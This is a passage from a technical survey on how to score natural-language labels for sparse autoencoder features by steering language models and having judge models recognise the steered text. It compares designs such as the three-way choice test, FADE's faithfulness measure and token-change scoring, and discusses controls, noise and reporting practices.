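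Llama's residual features have the lowest input score for activating-text labels (30.3) and the highest output score (71.8). A label that can't produce activating sentences may still identify steered text. One plausible reason is that the input test requires a label to identify the right trigger, which may be a particular word in a particular phrase, while the output test requires only the right theme. A label may therefore get a high output score even if it is wrong about everything except the general topic.

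### Newer labels and a layer near chance

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reuse both tests on larger models, with GPT-5.4-mini for their evaluations. They trained a model to read a feature's direction and write a label, and rewarded it when another model could use the label to write text that activated the feature. They compared its labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAE features. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o mini, and some features also have labels from stronger models such as GPT-5. The table gives the scores on the three-way test for two layers of each model.

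| Model and layer | Default labels | GPT-5 labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, first | 62.7 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, second | 57.3 | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, first | 69.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, second | 69.0 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B, first | 64.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B, second | 33.0 | 40.0 | 38.3 |

The percentages are all close to multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 features per cell and an uncertainty of about 5 points. Some differences within a row are therefore smaller than the uncertainty, but SAEExplainer scores highest in five of the six rows. This is surprising because its reward was based only on activation. It may have learned something about effects from the feature's decoder direction, which it receives as input and which steering adds.

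Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 as the explainer raised the input score by an average of 13 points across the six layers, and the output score by 3. An explainer that interprets activating text better describes what triggers the feature better, but this only partly improves its description of the effect of steering.

In the second layer of Gemma-2 27B, five kinds of label score between 33 and 40 percent. When every kind of label scores close to chance, the problem is more likely to be in the layer, the SAE or the steering than in the labels. Input scores are also low there, between 27 and 51 percent, compared with 55 to 83 percent in the model's other layer. Averaging this layer with the rest would lower the labels' scores because of a problem that the label writers can't fix.

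### Rating how strongly the concept appears

In another design, a judge rates each text for the labelled concept instead of picking out the steered text. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for faithfulness, one of its four measures of how well a label fits its feature. The other three are based on activation. Clarity is whether text written from the label activates the feature, responsiveness is whether the feature is more active on natural text that contains the concept, and purity is whether strong activation occurs only with the concept.

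To compute it, Puri and colleagues draw 50 passages from a corpus and let the subject model continue each one for 30 tokens, with the feature at seven settings. For an SAE feature, the settings are its highest natural activation multiplied by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. For a neuron, they multiply the value it has at each token by the same factors. The judge rates each continuation as 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is vaguely present and 2 if it is clearly present. After discarding the 1s, they take the share of 2s at each setting. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the list of these shares and $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero,

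$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Suppose that at ten times the maximum the judge gives 12 texts a 2, 8 texts a 1 and 30 texts a 0, and that no other setting gives a higher share. The share is $12/42 = 0.286$. If the baseline is 0.02, faithfulness is $0.266/0.98 = 0.27$. Steering closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a model that writes about the concept every time.

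*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text labels with a structured language, uses the same measure with the same three-point rating.

Puri and colleagues tested labels for features of a Gemma-2 2B SAE at layer 20. Labels made of the ten tokens that projection ranks highest had an average faithfulness of 0.29. The average was 0.21 for labels from activating text, whether from Neuronpedia or from their own improved pipeline, and also for labels made from words typical of the activating passages. For one feature that promotes words about trouble, the projection label listed "troubles, difficulties, problems" and scored higher than a label about the phrase "into trouble", even though the second label better described what activates the feature.

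This agrees with the result for Gemma's residual features on the three-way test, even though the judge procedure, prompts and way of setting the strength were different. But to save computation, the paper ran the steering only for labels with both clarity and responsiveness of at least 0.5. Projection labels had lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57 for labels from Puri and colleagues' own pipeline), so the two averages may cover different features. Another table in the paper lists 0.17 instead of 0.21 for both kinds of activating-text label, with their other three scores unchanged, perhaps because the two tables treat skipped features differently. The filter also removes the features whose triggers are hard to describe, although their effects may be clear.

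As with the GPT-5 labels, more work on describing what activates a feature did little to improve the faithfulness of activating-text labels. When Puri and colleagues raised the number of worked examples in the explainer's prompt from 0 to 20, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, but faithfulness stayed between 0.16 and 0.19. Showing the explainer 50 activating passages instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 and left faithfulness at 0.17.

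For neurons in the same model, faithfulness was about 0.01, compared with 0.16 or 0.17 for SAE features. This comparison mixes label quality with steering strength, because the interventions differ and were not matched by KL. Each neuron's current value was multiplied by 50, which does little where the value is close to zero, while each SAE feature was set to 50 times its highest natural value at every token.

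A faithfulness of 0.01 is also no better than chance. The formula uses the highest share from any setting, and the highest of several noisy shares tends to exceed the baseline. If steering had no effect and the judge found the concept in one text out of 200 on average at every setting, the average faithfulness with 50 texts per setting would still be about 0.015. At one text out of 50, it would be 0.03. Puri and colleagues report averages between 0.009 and 0.025 for neurons at four layers, so differences between those layers are not meaningful. A tester could avoid the bias by choosing the best setting on half of the passages and scoring it on the other half.

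Very broad labels cause a different problem, because they can get a perfect score for a small change. If the judge finds the concept in 90 percent of texts at baseline and in all of them at some setting, the score is $0.1/0.1 = 1$. Puri and colleagues assume that concepts are rare in ordinary text, and the measure is reliable only for labels that meet this condition.

### Matching labels to tokens without generating text

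In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score a label against the token changes that steering causes. They clamp or otherwise steer the feature in a context that activates it, record which tokens' scores rise and fall, and ask a judge which tokens the label describes. The label's score is the share of the total rise that it covers, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that it wrongly describes as promoted.

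In an invented example, the changes are +3 for "cute", +2 for "lovely", +1 for "table" and −2 for "fierce". The label "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. The label "adjectives for animals" covers the same two words but also "fierce", so it scores $(5-2)/6 = 0.5$, just enough to pass. This is the only design here that directly lowers a label's score for including words the feature suppresses.

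On 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, TokenChange labels scored 27.8 percent. Labels from DAFI, an agent that Liu and colleagues built to propose labels, run interventions and revise the labels, scored 66.7 percent. These are shares of score change, so they have no one-in-three chance level and are not comparable with the percentages in the earlier tables.

DAFI's lead is also as large as it is partly because its agent sees the score and may revise its label for up to ten rounds, whereas TokenChange gets one attempt without feedback. DAFI uses about 157 times as many tokens per feature. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the labels. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol judge the outputs again, it agreed with 87.1 percent of the pass or fail decisions. The comparison does not include a test on interventions that the agent never saw.

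### Faults that each design can catch

The table compares the three designs that judge generated text.

| Case | Intervention score | Three-way choice | FADE's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Often below zero | Passes one time in three | Near zero, with a small upward bias |
| Right topic, but too broad | Often lower than an exact label | Usually passes | Usually high |
| Effect appears only in some contexts | Can show, since prompts activate the feature | Easy to miss with three open prompts | Easy to miss with random passages |
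| Text that only repeats a word from the label | High | Passes | High |
| Turning the feature down brings out the concept | Missed if the tester only steers upwards | Can pass | Can be high |

A pass in the last row can be misleading. If a feature promotes war and suppresses peace, the label "peace" can still pass the three-way test because half of the texts are steered downwards. It can also get a high faithfulness score because the formula takes the best setting, whether positive or negative. Scoring upward and downward texts separately would reveal the error. Puri and colleagues also note that their measure barely registers the effect of a neuron that only makes a rare concept rarer.

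None of the three designs detects broken text. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether steered text is grammatical or meaningful, and much of it may be neither at settings as high as 50 times a feature's maximum. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research on SAEs, includes a check for broken text. A GPT-4o judge sees three unlabeled texts in shuffled order: one unsteered, one steered with the chosen feature and one steered with a random direction of equal length. The judge scores each text separately and flags any that is incoherent, badly repetitive or cut off. The test uses 20 prompts with two passes each.

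This keeps the degree of the effect, which a forced choice discards, and controls for the disturbance that any steering would cause. The strengths are still unequal, because a random direction of equal length may change the model's predictions much less than a feature does. Matching the two by KL divergence would fix that.

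## Checking that the score measures the label

A label can score well on an output test even if the judge ignored it, and an accurate label can score badly because the feature's effect is hard for anyone to recognise. Testers can check for both problems, mostly by rerunning the judge on existing texts.

### A rule that never reads the label

Input tests give the clearest warning. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of a GPT-2 small SAE. Fuzzing asks the judge whether marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia cuts the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91.3 percent of them the strongest token is the ninth and is marked. In the other passages, the software chooses which slots to mark using the same random seed every time, and it almost never marks the ninth.

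A rule that ignores the label and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating passages. The language models that judged the same passages given the label reached 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the marks on non-activating passages were actually placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the judges would not be significant. But a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969, and it doesn't depend on where they fall. Activating passages have 1.9 marks on average, and non-activating passages have 3.6.

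The judges may not have used these cues. Three judges each saw 11 activating passages where the ninth token had no mark. The rule rejects all 11, but each judge accepted 9 or 10, though 11 passages are too few to settle the matter. Chen also did not find that the flaw changes which features look best. For 49 features, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations from the label, both on the stored passages and on new ones that Chen cut at random offsets. Its average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. The new passages also differ in length and composition, so the cropping may explain only part of the fall.

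The flaw does undermine the level of the score. An accuracy of 0.838 is not evidence that the labels are good if a rule that ignores the labels does better. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a label-free rule gets on the same items.

### Which output tests give the answer away

Chen's study involves no steering, but one of its formulas carries over. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of whatever a judge can see, apart from the label, in items where the right answer is "yes", and $P_-$ the same for "no". For any judge that ignores the label,

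$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Suppose a test asks whether a text came from steering the labelled feature, and the "no" items are clean text. If steering simply promotes one token, that token has a probability of 22 percent at a KL of 0.25, and a 94 percent chance of appearing at least three times in 25 tokens. Clean text of that length rarely uses a content word three times. If it does so in 5 percent of cases, the rule "say yes if a content word appears three times", which ignores the label, has a balanced accuracy of $\tfrac12(1 + 0.94 - 0.05) = 0.945$. Real steering usually spreads its effect over many words, so the rule would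 do worse, but a language model can notice much subtler oddities than repetition.

The three-way choice test removes this advantage by using steered decoys. If the labelled feature and the decoys come from the same pool, a judge without the label scores one third on average, however observant it is.

This guarantee is easy to lose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29 percent of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs never activate on the corpus. A tester might take the labelled features from a catalogue that omits these inactive features, but take the decoys from the whole SAE. If the inactive features had vaguer effects, the judge could often find the right set by choosing the most coherent one. Failing to reach the KL target for some decoys would cause a similar problem.

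| Design | What can raise the score without a correct label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between steered and clean text | Choosing the odder text | Judge without a label |
| Choose among three steered sets | Nothing, if all features come from one pool | Judge without a label, which should score 33 percent |
| Rate text for a concept, with the feature steered and set to zero | A label that fits any disturbed text | Labels shuffled among features, and one stock label for all of them |
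| Compare a label's probability after steered and clean text | A label that fits any disturbed text | The same |

FADE's faithfulness measure and *Semantic Regexes* belong in the third row. Their judge rates each text for a stated concept, so it can't work without a label. Instead of removing the label, the tester can score a stock label, such as "repeated or unusual words", on every feature's steered text. A real label should do clearly better.

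### No label and the wrong label are different controls

In one of Chen's experiments, blank and shuffled labels gave different results, and neither showed how much could be predicted from the passages alone. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored passages to predict from a label which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. It kept 31 percent of that score when given another feature's label and 12 percent when given a blank one. But when Chen trained the same model without any labels, it scored 0.438, or 83 percent of the full score.

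The model probably did badly with a blank label because its training included none, and a wrong label can mislead it. The model trained without labels had to learn to use whatever clues the passages contained. So a low score with a blank or wrong label shows that the judge responds to the label, but doesn't show that the items are free of clues.

For a language-model judge, the equivalent is a prompt that asks the question without mentioning a label: "One of these sets comes from the feature under test, and the others come from other features. Which is it?" Deleting the label from the normal prompt would leave the judge looking for an explanation that isn't there. It also helps to tell the judge what clues to look for, such as repetition or a single strong theme, because the control should measure the best the judge can do without a label.

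The shuffled label tests whether the score depends on having this feature's label or whether any plausible label would do. In the three-way choice test, the shuffled label should come from a feature outside the three sets. If it belonged to one of the decoys, the judge would often choose that decoy, and the control would fall below one third even if the test were sound. A shuffled label that scores well above one third points to a fault in the set-up, such as sets in a fixed order. The intervention score already includes this control.

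### Labels made from the words under test

A more basic objection applies to labels that come from vocabulary projection. The explainer writes the label from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. Steering adds that direction, which fills the text with those tokens, and the judge is instructed to look for the label's "literal words". A pass may then show only that steering produced the tokens the label was based on. The output score of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* has this overlap by design, because it checks for the projected tokens themselves.

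One defence of projection labels' high scores is that a label is faithful to the output if it predicts how the feature affects the output. Puri and colleagues expected projection labels to get the highest faithfulness scores, and they did. They call this natural for a method that looks at what a feature promotes. Labels from activating text also do best on tests that use activating text, and few people find that suspicious as long as the judge's passages are new. Projection uses only the model's weights, so its labels can't have been fitted to the test texts.

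The test is also not a tautology. Projection labels would pass a tautological test nearly always, but their recognition rate on Gemma-2 2B's residual features was only about a third. The word-list format alone doesn't explain the projection labels' advantage, since Puri and colleagues' labels made from words typical of the activating passages were also lists and scored lower.

Using the same examples to write and score a label is a separate fault that is easier to fix. Chen found that in Delphi's current code, 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature also appeared in the explainer's prompt, because the software samples both sets with the same random seed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise a similar concern about one of their own input comparisons, where the labels may have had an advantage because they were generated from the same data that people compared them with. For an output test, the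 fix is to generate the scoring texts from prompts that were not given to the explainer.

I think the reply succeeds for a modest claim and not for a stronger one.

 If a label only has to say which words a feature will push into the text, matching those words is the right test. If it is supposed to name a concept, the effect should go beyond the words on the explainer's list. A stricter test could check this in several ways:

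- Delete the listed words and the label's own words from all the texts, then ask the judge again. For the feature labelled as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", one steered text describes an epidemic as contagious and its cases as out of control, so the theme survives the deletion. Of the purchasing feature's repetitive text at a KL of 1, almost nothing would be left.
- Count how often the label's words occur in each set and pick the set with the most. If the language-model judge does no better than this rule, the score measures word overlap.
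- Have another model rewrite the label without any of the listed words. A label about "war, battle, soldiers" might become "armed conflict", and it should still lead the judge to the right set.
- Use longer texts, in which a concept can affect the plot, the argument or the speaker's manner as well as the choice of words.

### Whether people agree with the judge

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two studies with people, one of them to check whether a language model could replace human judges in the three-way choice test. Three graduate students read labels for 100 features, half from Llama-3.1 8B and half from Gemma-2 2B, and picked the matching set of texts for each. The team then applied a procedure from Calderon, Reichart and Dror's *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

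The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining annotators. The model wins against that person if it does significantly better once it is given an allowance for being cheaper than a human. The winning rate is the share of annotators the model beats, and a rate of at least 0.5 justifies using the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the allowance at 0.15 because their annotators were graduate students, and found a winning rate of 1 with a p-value of 0.03.

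This is good support for the judge, but it has limits. Because of the allowance, the model can win against an annotator while agreeing slightly less well with the others than that annotator does, so a rate of 1 doesn't prove that the model is better than people. With three annotators, the rate can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. All the labels came from projection, the kind most likely to share words with the steered text, so the result is weak evidence of how the judge handles labels from activating text or long joined labels.

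In the other study, six graduate students rated how well labels for 100 random SAE features of Gemma-2 2B described what activates each feature and how it affects the output. The labels came from activating text, projection and Ensemble Raw, which combines the evidence. The ratings mostly agreed with the automatic tests. Activating-text labels did better than projection labels on inputs but worse on outputs, and Ensemble Raw was best on both. However, projection labels did slightly worse on outputs than expected from the automatic test.

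Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that people have trouble seeing subtle changes across many texts, and point out that the model outperformed the annotators in the other study. They may be right, but this difficulty should lower the ratings of all three kinds of label, and the shortfall they report is for projection. Alternatively, the judge may give more credit for literal matches than people do. Having people and the model repeat the task with the listed words deleted would help decide between the two explanations.

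Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. Puri and colleagues compared several models' concept ratings with those of GPT-4o on ordinary text. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating for 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79 percent of those it rated as clearly containing it, and 45 percent of those in between. Llama-3.1 8B agreed with GPT-4o on 82, 86 and 15 percent of the same three groups. FADE discards texts with the middle rating, which removes the least reliable cases, but the score still changes if a different judge moves texts into or out of that category. Steered text is often stranger than ordinary text, so a tester should check agreement on a sample of it.

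### A bad label or an unclear feature

A label can fail because it is poorly written or because the feature has no effect that a short phrase could describe. Writing a better label, the usual response, helps only in the first case. Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the same distinction on the input side by testing the feature without any label, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, first posted in 2025.

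Their main method is intruder detection. The judge gets five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. If the judge succeeds, the activating passages have something recognisable in common, even if nobody has described it.

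On 105 features from SAEs of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, people found the intruder 64 percent of the time. They were right over 80 percent of the time on a third of the features and under 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A judge of that size also computes the probabilities in the intervention score, but it is the base version and does a different task.

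If a feature does well on intruder detection but its label does badly on fuzzing, either the label is poor or the pattern is one that people can recognise but can't state briefly. Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that every interpretable feature can be described in a few words. If both scores are low, a new label is unlikely to help.

Comparing FADE's measures can help show whether a low score comes from the label or the feature. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled just "belt". Text written from that label doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low, while responsiveness and purity stay high because the label is close to the right concept. The label is at fault here, but low purity can mean that the feature itself responds strongly to several unrelated things, and a more precise label for one of them won't change that.

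The same reasoning applies to comparisons between SAEs. Puri and colleagues' labels scored 0.46 on clarity and 0.15 on faithfulness for a Gemma-2 2B SAE with 65,000 features, compared with 0.57 and 0.17 for one with 16,000. The researchers suspect that the larger SAE splits concepts more finely and that the explainer has trouble expressing the distinctions. If so, using the scores to judge the SAEs would mistake the explainer's difficulty for a flaw in the features.

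Intruder detection can be applied to steered outputs with little change. The judge gets five texts, each from a different prompt. Four are steered with one feature and the fifth with another feature at the same KL, and the judge picks the odd one out. The KL has to match because otherwise the judge could find the intruder by how strange the text is. The results combine with the label's score as follows.

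| Intruder found without a label | Label's output score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | High | The feature has a clear effect and the label describes it |
| Usually | Low | The label is wrong, or no short label fits |
| Rarely | Low | The effect is too weak or varied to recognise in these texts |
| Rarely | High | The label points out a subtle effect, or the test leaks the answer |

Comparing recognition rates on the choice test and the intruder test gives a rough idea of how much a better label could gain. If the judge guesses at random whenever it doesn't recognize the answer, an accuracy of $a$ on five options corresponds to a recognition rate of $(5a-1)/4$. Suppose the labels for a layer pass the three-way choice test half the time, which is a recognition rate of 25 percent. If the judge finds 40 percent of the intruders, its recognition rate is also 25 percent, and the labels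 capture about as much as the texts reveal. If it finds 80 percent, the rate is 75 percent, and the labels miss most of what the texts reveal. The comparison is approximate because the two tests show the judge different amounts of text.

A steering effect can be recognisable but uninteresting. The intruder is easy to find among texts that all repeat one word, and it can also be easy to find among texts steered with a random direction, so random directions are a useful control here too.

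### How much a score changes when the test runs again

Puri and colleagues, like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, acknowledge that their results are noisy, and attribute the variance to features that are hard to interpret and labels of uneven quality. Pooling many features makes the average more reliable, but not the verdict on any one label. Suppose the judge recognises the steered text for 35 percent of the features and guesses for the rest, with a one-in-three chance of being right. If the tester ran the test twice, the verdicts would differ for $0.65 \times 2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 \approx 29$ percent of the features.

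Choosing the better of two labels for one feature is especially hard. Chen scored all 105 Neuronpedia labels for 49 features, most of which had two each, and split each feature's passages in half. The two halves gave different best labels for 25 percent of features on one data set and 31 percent on the other. The two data sets gave different best labels for 29 percent, so the difference between them was about the same as the noise within each.

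A tester can find the source of the noise in an output test by repeating one step at a time, first asking the judge again about the same texts, then drawing new decoys, then generating new texts. Jev's answers to identical inputs had a correlation above 0.99, which suggests that the judge's randomness may be the smallest source of noise. If so, adding texts and decoys would help more than repeating judgments.

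### What to report with a score

A reader can judge an output score if the report gives:

- the subject model, layer and SAE, how the tester chose the features, and how many missed the KL target or produced only broken text;
- the steering method, the tokens it covered, the KL target and the average KL reached, the prompts and the length of the texts;
- the evidence the explainer saw, and whether any of it came from the scoring prompts;
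- the judge model and its full prompt, including any instruction to look for literal words;
- the scores of a judge without a label, of shuffled labels and of a word-counting rule, all on the same texts;
- how often the judge agrees with people on steered text, for each kind of label;
- how well a judge can recognise the feature's steered texts without any label;
- an interval for the average, and the share of verdicts that change when the whole test runs again.

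## Features with clear effects and unclear triggers

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. It is feature 157 in an SAE at layer 32 with 131,000 features. Its detection score is 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. For SAEs of this size in the same model, the median score was 0.74, and three quarters of the features scored above 0.63.

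They call this an output feature, defined as a feature that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in natural language. The definition doesn't mention triggers, so an output feature can also have a clear trigger, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. The difficult cases are those like the reputation feature, where the usual pipeline produces a poor label although a good one exists.

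### Why the trigger is hard to state

According to Paulo and colleagues, the reputation feature activates in contexts where the next token is likely to relate to reputation. Three invented examples are "The scandal damaged the bank's", "The restaurant has earned a" and "He spent years trying to restore his good". These share no topic or characteristic word, but a language model predicts the same sort of word after each. A full description of the trigger would have to explain how the model makes that prediction, including the information it uses about scandals, restaurants and set phrases.

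A short input label is possible, for example "text after which a word about reputation is likely". It's accurate, but a judge can apply it only by predicting the next word at each point in the passage. A judge that just looks for reputation words will often be wrong. Suppose that where the feature is active, the model gives such words an average probability of 30 percent, and that its predictions are well calibrated. Then some other word comes next in 70 percent of the activating passages. If the judge accepts only passages that contain a reputation word, and 2 percent of the non-activating passages contain one, its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(0.30 + 0.98) = 0.64$. That is close to the real feature's score, even though the label correctly describes the feature's effect.

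An input test could allow for this. The tester would end each activating passage just after the token with the strongest activation, end the other passages at random points, and ask the judge whether a word that fits the label could plausibly come next. The judge would have to predict text about as well as the subject model does, which is reasonable to expect when the subject model is small.

### Fuzzing scores against intervention scores

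Paulo and colleagues expected some features to get low input scores because their effects describe them better than their triggers do. To check, they gave each feature one label based on activating text, which they scored by fuzzing, and another based on the effects of steering, which they scored with the intervention score. At layer 32, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, and many features that an input pipeline would have left without a usable label had a good effect label.

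The pattern doesn't hold in every layer. In the early layers, all the intervention scores are small, so there is little for the fuzzing scores to correlate with. The two scores also correlate little at layer 41, the last layer, and Paulo and colleagues say the reason is less clear.

The scoring prompts may account for part of the negative correlation. These prompts activate the feature, so a label that matches the trigger is already fairly probable before steering, and its probability has less room to rise. Features that are easy to label from their inputs would therefore tend to get lower intervention scores, even if their effects were just as easy to describe. Repeating the comparison with open-ended prompts would show how much of the correlation remains.

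### Two scores based on a list of tokens

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov score each feature's relation to the input and to the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for the feature. This list, $\ell$, stands in for a written label.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences from Neuronpedia on which the feature is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens,

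$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

This is the share of the top activating tokens that also appear in the list.

The output score described earlier uses only a steered run. The full version subtracts the result of a clean run on the same prompt. Steering raises the feature's value by ten times the highest activation that any feature has on that prompt. If $\ell^*$ is the best-ranked listed token in a run,

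$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{clean}}$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{clean}}$ is close to zero, so a single steered pass is enough in practice.

The rank hardly affects the output score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of at least 1 percent can't rank below 100th, so its rank factor is above 0.999. The score is therefore almost the same as the probability of the most likely listed token, which penalises features that spread their effect over several words. If steering gives each of the 20 listed tokens a probability of 4 percent, they have 80 percent of the total probability but the score is only about 0.04, compared with about 0.40 if steering gives one listed token 40 percent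 and the others nothing.

Arad and her co-authors illustrate the two kinds of feature with these examples from Gemma-2 2B, steered after the words "She saw a".

| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Top projected tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | A teacher who teaches someone's son | A girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess |
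| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

Feature 9508 activates on the word "primary". Turning it up far enough makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", so it writes "school". The hair feature makes the model write the word that the feature's direction promotes.

"Words about schools" would describe the effect of feature 9508 well, even though the feature's output score is near zero. Arad and her co-authors class the moderately steered text as showing no steering effect, but a sentence about a teacher looks like an early sign of one. In the three-way choice test, a judge given a label about schools might well pick out this feature's texts. The output score is presumably low because "school" is not among the 20 projected tokens. The score measures whether projection predicts the effect, so a feature can score low and still be an output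 feature by Paulo and colleagues' definition.

In the same way, the hair feature's input score of 0 doesn't mean its trigger is unclear, because the input score measures whether a feature promotes the tokens that activate it. A feature that predicts "hair" should be active on the word before, such as "blonde" or "curly". Even if it were active only on hair colours, its input score would be 0, because none of those words is a form of "hair". A tester still needs detection, fuzzing or intruder detection to find out whether the trigger is hard to state.

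### High scores on both

Arad and her co-authors sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, or 2,600 and 4,200 features in total. Most scored high on one measure and close to zero on the other, or low on both. This partly follows from the definitions. Both scores use the same list, so a feature that scores high on both must promote words from the set that activates it. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so such a feature would seldom help the model predict the next token.

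The exceptions, called hybrid features, activate on one word and make the model write a word that often follows it. Feature 6820 in layer 18 activates on "contact", with an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Steering it makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly. "Lenses" is on the feature's list, but well below "contact". Similarly, steering a feature for "mission" produces "statement", and steering a feature for "long" produces "term".

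To check this more widely, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they occur together less often. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 promoted tokens that tend to occur with the top token on their lists, regardless of their output scores. Features with high output scores and low input scores had negative values on average. They mostly promote the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself. The measurement covers only the 100 to 200 token pairs per model for which a standard corpus had values.

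Hybrid features therefore seem to work like the "primary" feature, except that the list of projected tokens also includes the word that usually comes next. An explainer that reads the projected tokens of feature 6820 will probably write a label about contact, but steering with the feature fills the text with mentions of lenses. TokenChange runs the later layers, so it should rank "lenses" higher.

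### Why late layers score higher on outputs

In both Gemma models, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, input scores fall to nearly zero and output scores rise. Features in between score low on both. Intervention scores also rise with depth, and Paulo and colleagues suspect this is because later layers are closer to the output.

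Part of the rise in output score must come from later layers being closer to the output. The token list comes from projecting the feature's direction onto the vocabulary, so steering in the last layer pushes the model almost directly towards the listed tokens. At layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B, the push passes through 17 more layers, which can turn a push towards "primary" into one towards "school". Even a random direction in the last layer might raise the probability of its own projected tokens. Scoring random directions at every layer would show how much of the rise comes from the scoring method.

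Closeness to the output can't be the whole explanation, though, because Paulo and colleagues' random features had uninterpretable effects even in late layers. The fall in input scores is also independent evidence, because computing those scores involves no steering. Projection is most reliable in late layers, where it shows that features promote tokens other than those that activate them, as one would expect if late features mainly determine the next word.

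The high input scores in early layers are harder to interpret. Arad and her co-authors cite them as a sign that projection gives meaningful tokens even in layers 0 and 1. But Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early feature that detects "primary" may have a direction close to the vector for "primary". Projecting that direction would then return "primary" almost automatically. In a model with two separate matrices, a similar feature could have a much lower input score. The researchers acknowledge that their results cover only Gemma 2 models and residual-stream features.

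They suggest that the middle layers score low on both because their features play intermediate roles. Some of these features probably have effects that a list of tokens can't capture, like some of the persona features that Danilov and colleagues labelled.

Other features may affect attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws information from earlier positions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to examine whether a feature changes which earlier positions the current one draws from, and whether it makes later positions draw more from the current one. A feature can have a precise role of this kind without matching any recognisable token on the input or output side, so neither a trigger label nor a list of promoted words would describe it.

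A feature may also do the same job in every context but promote different words each time. For example, a feature might make the model repeat the most recent name in the text, promoting "Anna" in one prompt and "Omar" in the next. Averaging token changes over many prompts would hide this effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how comparable a feature's effects are across contexts. It distinguishes effects that carry over from one context to another, effects that vary in a structured way, and effects too diffuse for a simple explanation. A single label that describes the promoted words suits only the first kind. A feature whose effects vary in a structured way needs a label that states the rule, and testing that label requires prompts in which the rule predicts different words.

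### When the trigger and the effect have different labels

Two labels for the same feature can both be right, as with the feature that is active on business text and promotes the concept of war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that it promotes war in social and business settings, as in "bidding war" or "culture war". This combined label is plausible, but it needs its own test.

The tester could steer the feature after business prompts and again after prompts such as "I think". If the model writes about bidding wars after the business prompts and armies after "I think", the feature promotes war in general and the prompt determines which kind. If it writes about price wars even after "I think", the effect is narrower than the label "war". On ordinary text, the feature is active only in the business setting, so the combined label describes what it does in normal use. Someone steering with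 the feature needs the effect label, because steering also activates it on text where it would otherwise be inactive.

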